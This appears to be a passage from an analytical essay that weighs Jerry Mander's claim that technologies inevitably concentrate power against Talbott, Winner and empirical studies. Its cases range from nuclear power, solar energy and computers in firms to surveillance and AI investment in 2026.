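In the passage Talbott quotes, Mander wrote that each stage of technology leads "inevitably" to the next and people can change the outcome only a little. Yet in the same book he rejected the saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle. In 2014 he said that putting the genie back required only "public discussion and empowerment".

Mander could have meant that the next stages are inevitable only while nobody has the power to stop them. He told Ingram that there were "no controls on technological invention or evolution", which implies that controls could change the outcome. He made a similar argument about trade in the Los Angeles Times' *Global Economy*, where he called the world economy "a thought-up system" and said, "It is only inevitable if we say it is." Reading his claim about technology the same way would remove the contradiction, but it would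 also make "inevitably" mean little more than "unless people act", which is much weaker than what he wrote.

Another possibility is that people can refuse a technology early but not after it has become part of the system. Mander's career supports the first half. According to The Sun, his advertisements helped block the American supersonic airliner, a project with powerful backers. No town or industry yet depended on the aircraft, so it was fairly easy to abandon. But timing cannot be the whole answer, because the saying he rejected, about the genie out of the bottle, refers to technologies that have already been released.

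A story Mander told London is more damaging to the claim about inevitability. San Francisco once had trains across the Bay Bridge, and Los Angeles had good public transport. Mander said that the car and oil industries had conspired to destroy both. Historians disagree about how much the companies' actions mattered, since many streetcar lines were already losing money. But if Mander was right, a few companies removed a working technology on which whole cities depended. Even a technology that is part of the system can evidently be removed when someone with enough money wants it gone, and Mander added that people were now studying how to put the trains back. On this evidence he should have said that established technologies are expensive to remove and have rich defenders. Unlike "inevitably", that claim is compatible with his rule about refusal.

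### Talbott's objection

Talbott agreed with Mander that technology was out of control, but he thought the bias of machines came from habits of thought, which people can change. He listed the computer's faults much as Mander might have done: it works with abstractions, turns qualities into quantities, puts distance between its users and favours efficient manipulation over other kinds of relationship. He argued that all of these had long been tendencies in people's own thinking, especially under the influence of science, and that the independent life machines seem to have is really people's own.

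Talbott added that nobody could now stop technology by "brute, external force", because technology itself runs on that kind of force. He also thought that rejecting computers outright meant giving up responsibility for them. He compared people to gardeners, who must invent things however much they revere the garden. Mumford is closer to Talbott than to Mander on this point. Mumford attributed the danger to democracy to human compulsions older than the wheel, rather than to any particular discovery or electronic invention.

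Mander's other statements allow two replies to Talbott, though he was not answering Talbott when he made them. One is that machines form people's habits as well as expressing them. He told London that people who play video games train their hands and eyes to the program's speed, and that "we have to become a little like them in order to use them." On this view, people who work at computers all day undo their own efforts to think less like them. But if machines shape people so thoroughly, it is hard to see how a public that has grown up with them could decide to refuse them, as Mander wanted.

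The other reply is that people can change their minds without changing the machine. Mander told Mendizza that his television book sold better in Los Angeles and Hollywood than anywhere else. He had seen it on the tables of producers who joked about having no television at home but kept making programmes because they saw no way out. Talbott could answer that these producers had joked without changing their habits, and that the rules that kept them making programmes are human habits too. Mander partly agreed, telling Mendizza that people had made those rules themselves and were "caught in our own creation".

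Talbott acknowledged that his own course was difficult. He found it nearly unthinkable that people would either tame technology or reject it, and he could not say which was less likely.

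## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

Mander wrote in his book on television that people who accept nuclear power plants also accept an elite to run them. The political theorist Langdon Winner quoted that line in his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980; revised in *The Whale and the Reactor*, 1986), though he credited it to "a contemporary writer" and named Mander only in a note. Winner used the line to illustrate the claim that some technologies *require* a certain political order. He distinguished this from the weaker claim that a technology is "strongly compatible" with a certain order but could also work under another.

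By "requires" Winner meant practical necessity, in the sense that a car requires wheels. His plainest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that it needs a rigid chain of command under any government. An older case comes from Friedrich Engels, who told the anarchists in 1872 that authority would survive the revolution. He argued that even in a worker-owned cotton mill, the steam engine would set the hours and somebody would have to coordinate the tasks. Winner pointed out that Marx had argued nearly the opposite in *Capital*, that modern machinery would eventually do away with the old hierarchy of the workshop. Since Marx and Engels disagreed about what a cotton mill required, we shouldn't expect it to be obvious what a computer requires.

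The business historian Alfred Chandler held that railways needed a hierarchy of salaried managers because traditional family firms could not run them. Others cited car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that large systems could do without such hierarchies. The claim that a system requires hierarchy often means only that the alternative would be slower or cost more. Winner left open whether large systems need hierarchy, and thought the question was only partly empirical, since people must also decide how much efficiency to give up so that workers can have a say.

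Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. Mander's line is true inside a nuclear plant, which needs specialists and guards. Denis Hayes, an environmentalist whom Winner quotes, went much further and wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible "only in a totalitarian state." Winner feared that if the industry recycled plutonium as fuel, the risk of theft would bring wiretaps, informers and even martial law.

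France is a good test of these fears because it has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and has recycled plutonium in them since the 1980s. Armed police escort the plutonium shipments, but the country is still a democracy. Private companies, state firms and Soviet ministries have all run reactors, so nuclear power requires a large, guarded organization but does not determine who owns it or what kind of government the country has.

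Most of the technologies Mander wrote about resemble Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester more than the reactor. Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester, which cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but had a price of more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although tomato production rose. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. The harvester's price and size were enough to favour big farms, even if Pitt could have searched the machine for values and found none. But it did not require big farms as a bomb requires a chain of command, because neighbours could have shared a machine or the university could have designed a smaller one.

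Brian Martin made a similar distinction between nuclear power and television in 1980, when he discussed Mander's television book for activists who wanted local self-management. He accepted much of Mander's criticism and advised them to watch as little television as possible. He thought nuclear power was too dangerous, large, costly and complex for workers or neighbours to control directly, unless somebody invented a clean, cheap, small reactor. But he thought workers and communities could conceivably make television sets, run stations and produce programmes themselves, and that cheap video cassettes were bringing this nearer. He doubted that any of this yet threatened the big broadcasters.

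Mander had ruled out any such change of control, and Martin was right to disagree. Anyone with a phone can now make a programme and publish it, though most people watch such programmes on sites that a few companies own. Control did not have to stay with the broadcasters, but much of it is concentrated again, as one would expect of a technology that favours large owners without requiring them. Martin's comparison does not answer another of Mander's complaints. Martin wrote that in television "a few people do something and many people watch," which would be just as true of a station owned by a village.

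### Whether solar power localizes

Winner doubted that any source of energy was inherently democratic. He expected the social effects of renewable energy to depend on the equipment people chose and the institutions they built to deliver it. The evidence on solar power mostly supports him over Mander. Small systems, such as those on roofs, made up only about a third of US solar capacity in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In the same year, the International Energy Agency put China's share of panel manufacture above 80 per cent at every stage, from raw polysilicon to the finished panel.

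A large field of solar panels usually produces cheaper electricity than the same panels spread over many roofs, because the installer can divide the costs of labour, permits and equipment among more panels. This contradicts Mander's view that solar power works best on a small scale. His claim still holds in part, because one panel works on one roof, whereas nobody can buy a thousandth of a nuclear reactor, so solar power makes small ownership possible without making it likely.

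Socialists are now having the same argument among themselves. Matthew Huber and Fred Stafford want publicly owned electricity, generated mainly by large nuclear plants. Huber argues that unions can organize a power station more easily than scattered wind and solar farms, and that the utility company Duke Energy "does not care if you set up a locally owned micro-grid." Like Mander, Huber thinks the form of a technology helps some people against others, but he prefers large systems to small ones.

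Pirani (2024), in *Socialism and Electricity*, replies that nuclear power requires a strong state and has close ties to the military. He overstates the link when he writes that only reactors produce the material for bombs, because a state can also enrich uranium without a reactor. He is more careful about renewables, accepting that corporations and states control most of them and calling it a mistake to equate technical with political decentralization. He also notes that nearly all rooftop panels connect to the grid, so communities that run their own systems off the grid, as Mander imagined, are rare.

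Pirani's best example is Denmark, where wind power began with a cooperative movement and the state later brought in corporations. It shows that neighbours can own turbines, which Huber gives too little weight, and that a technology can pass from local hands to large companies, which Mander did not expect of the technologies he approved of. Pirani says that people have not yet tested how far cooperatives and town-owned utilities could go. He is probably right, though doing so would test laws and finance as much as solar panels.

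### Whether computers favour large institutions

When Mander wrote his 1985 essay, many people expected computers to do the opposite of what he feared. Winner collected their forecasts in a chapter called "Mythinformation". The best-selling author John Naisbitt promised that "the computer will smash the pyramid", because companies could now keep track of people with a computer instead of layers of managers. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined an election campaign as months of discussion among voters and candidates over a network. Others thought that cheap machines would give everyone information that only the powerful had before.

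Winner replied that information is not power, since a person may know what to do but lack the means to do it. Much as Mander did, he expected the main gains to go to transnational companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces. But his reason was that people who already have money and position are usually best placed to exploit anything new. That would also be true of a printing press, so it does not show that computers have a bias of their own. Winner also allowed that a society full of computers could become more equal if people worked to make it so. Talbott (1995), in *The Future Does Not Compute*, thought both sides' arguments were still flourishing "on roughly equal terms."

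The first evidence favoured the optimists. In 1991, the year of Mander's book, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues wrote *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, which compared investment in information technology across American industries with four measures of firm size. The version published in 1994 reported broad evidence that investment was associated with a shift to smaller firms. One likely explanation is that computers make it cheaper to deal with outside suppliers, so a company can buy what it used to make. Smaller firms don't necessarily spread power, because a company that closes its factory and hires contractors has fewer employees but may control the work as closely as before.

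In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) studied how technology affects who makes decisions in companies. They began with two jobs that had changed in opposite directions. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not consult their governments in time, but easier communication had reduced them to spokesmen. Nurses could now use computers to diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor. The economists therefore expected decisions to move down a hierarchy when technology made information easier to get, and up when it made communication easier.

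Bloom and his colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The economists then matched the answers with records of each firm's software and networks. Managers had more autonomy, by about 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the firms' scores vary), in firms with planning software that put data on stocks, orders and finance in one place, and less autonomy, by almost the same amount, in firms with an internal network. The economists tried to rule out other explanations, for instance by comparing firms at different distances from the German town where the leading planning software began, but they admitted that these checks were weaker than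 they would have liked.

The study bears on Mander's argument that faster communication extends central control. Its result for networks supports him, but its result for planning software goes against him, so "the computer" is too broad a category for his claim. The study does not address his larger point about companies and everyone else, because a plant manager with more freedom to invest is still investing for the company.

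Mander's guess that a supermarket chain gains more from computers than a small food shop has better support. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used Census records on about 5,000 American firms. In an earlier summary of the work, which covered 2004 to 2013, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang divided the firms in each industry into five groups by sales. More spending on technology per worker went with a gain in revenue that was larger in each successive group, from smallest firms to largest, but was statistically distinguishable from zero only among the larger firms. When a firm raised that spending by 1 per cent, workers' share of its revenue fell by about 0.1 per cent.

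They explain that software costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. The pharmacy chain CVS could work out a digital procedure once and install it in 4,000 shops, while an independent chemist who did the same work could use it in only one. This advantage comes from the form of the technology and would exist whether the chain's owners were greedy or kind. It is the best evidence for Mander's view of computers in business, though it does not confirm his claim of "twice as much".

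There are two reasons for caution. First, to argue that technology caused the growth, the economists relied partly on the share of desk workers in each industry, because industries with more desk workers adopt computers sooner. But those industries may have become concentrated for other reasons, such as mergers. Second, Brynjolfsson had found that computers were associated with smaller firms in the earlier period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed at a conference in 2025 that the average manufacturer has shrunk while firms in retail, wholesale and services have grown, so the mix of industries may explain part of the difference. Even so, an effect that changes direction with the decade or the industry is not quite what Mander meant by an inherent consequence.

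Ownership may also explain some of the rise in concentration. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found a strong link between rising concentration and proprietary systems, which firms keep for their own use. If the leading firms pull ahead because rivals cannot use their software, a law requiring them to license it might narrow the gap. Mander could answer that only large firms can afford to develop such systems. Both explanations could be true, and a study that measures only spending and market share cannot separate them.

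For governments, the clearest evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local officials bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. According to ScienceBlog, they used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts. MIT News reports that using the technology also increased the country's capacity to innovate.

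These results support Mander's fear of surveillance. They show that an autocracy can use AI to stay in power, and that its purchases help the AI industry. But the Chinese state was an autocracy long before it had facial recognition, so the study does not show that the technology creates such states or would have the same effect in a democracy. The economists also did not set out to measure what protesters gained from their phones, so the results cannot show who benefited *most*.

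### Artificial intelligence in 2026

The companies that now pay for AI are a clear example of the large institutions Mander wrote about. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI. Several of them also rent out computing power, so a smaller firm that wants to compete with them may have to become their customer.

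Armed forces also buy from AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An army can combine a model with satellites, intelligence files and weapons that no citizen has, so it may gain far more than a citizen from the same software. Mander's worst case was a computer that launches missiles by itself. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check that they do, but both leaders at least treated automatic launch as something governments can refuse.

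On the other side, more than a billion people use AI, many for free, to do work they would once have had to pay a professional for or leave undone. Developers also release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's permission. The best of these come from Chinese companies and are only months behind the strongest public models. Small ones run on a laptop, and the largest need expensive chips that a university or a town could still afford.

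Open-weight models are like solar panels in that a person can own and run one at home, but somebody else had to make it, and making the best ones takes a very large organization. Open-weight models spread control over use much more than control over production. That still benefits the user a good deal, because a company cannot withdraw a model that is already on the user's machine.

This spending shows only who is paying for AI, not that AI concentrates power. The five companies were already among the richest in the world from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing, and rich companies buy more of anything expensive, so their spending is not evidence that AI made them rich. Laws on mergers, copyright and the export of chips also affect who can compete, and those laws could change while the technology stayed the same.

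To show that the form of AI is responsible, one would have to find a feature that would concentrate control even if everyone had started equal. The best candidate is the cost of training, which a developer pays before serving a single user and can then spread over millions. But AI differs somewhat from CVS's software because each answer uses chips and electricity, so serving another million people costs real money. The cost of reaching any given level of ability has also been falling, which lets smaller organizations do what only the largest could do a few years earlier, though by then the largest have more capable models.

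Even if the best models always need enormous data centres, and therefore large institutions to run them, those institutions need not be private companies. Several governments jointly fund CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because none wanted to build its accelerators alone, and they could train a model in the same way. Mander would have said that such a public body was still too large and remote for ordinary people to control, but someone who objects mainly to five companies owning the machines would consider it a great improvement.
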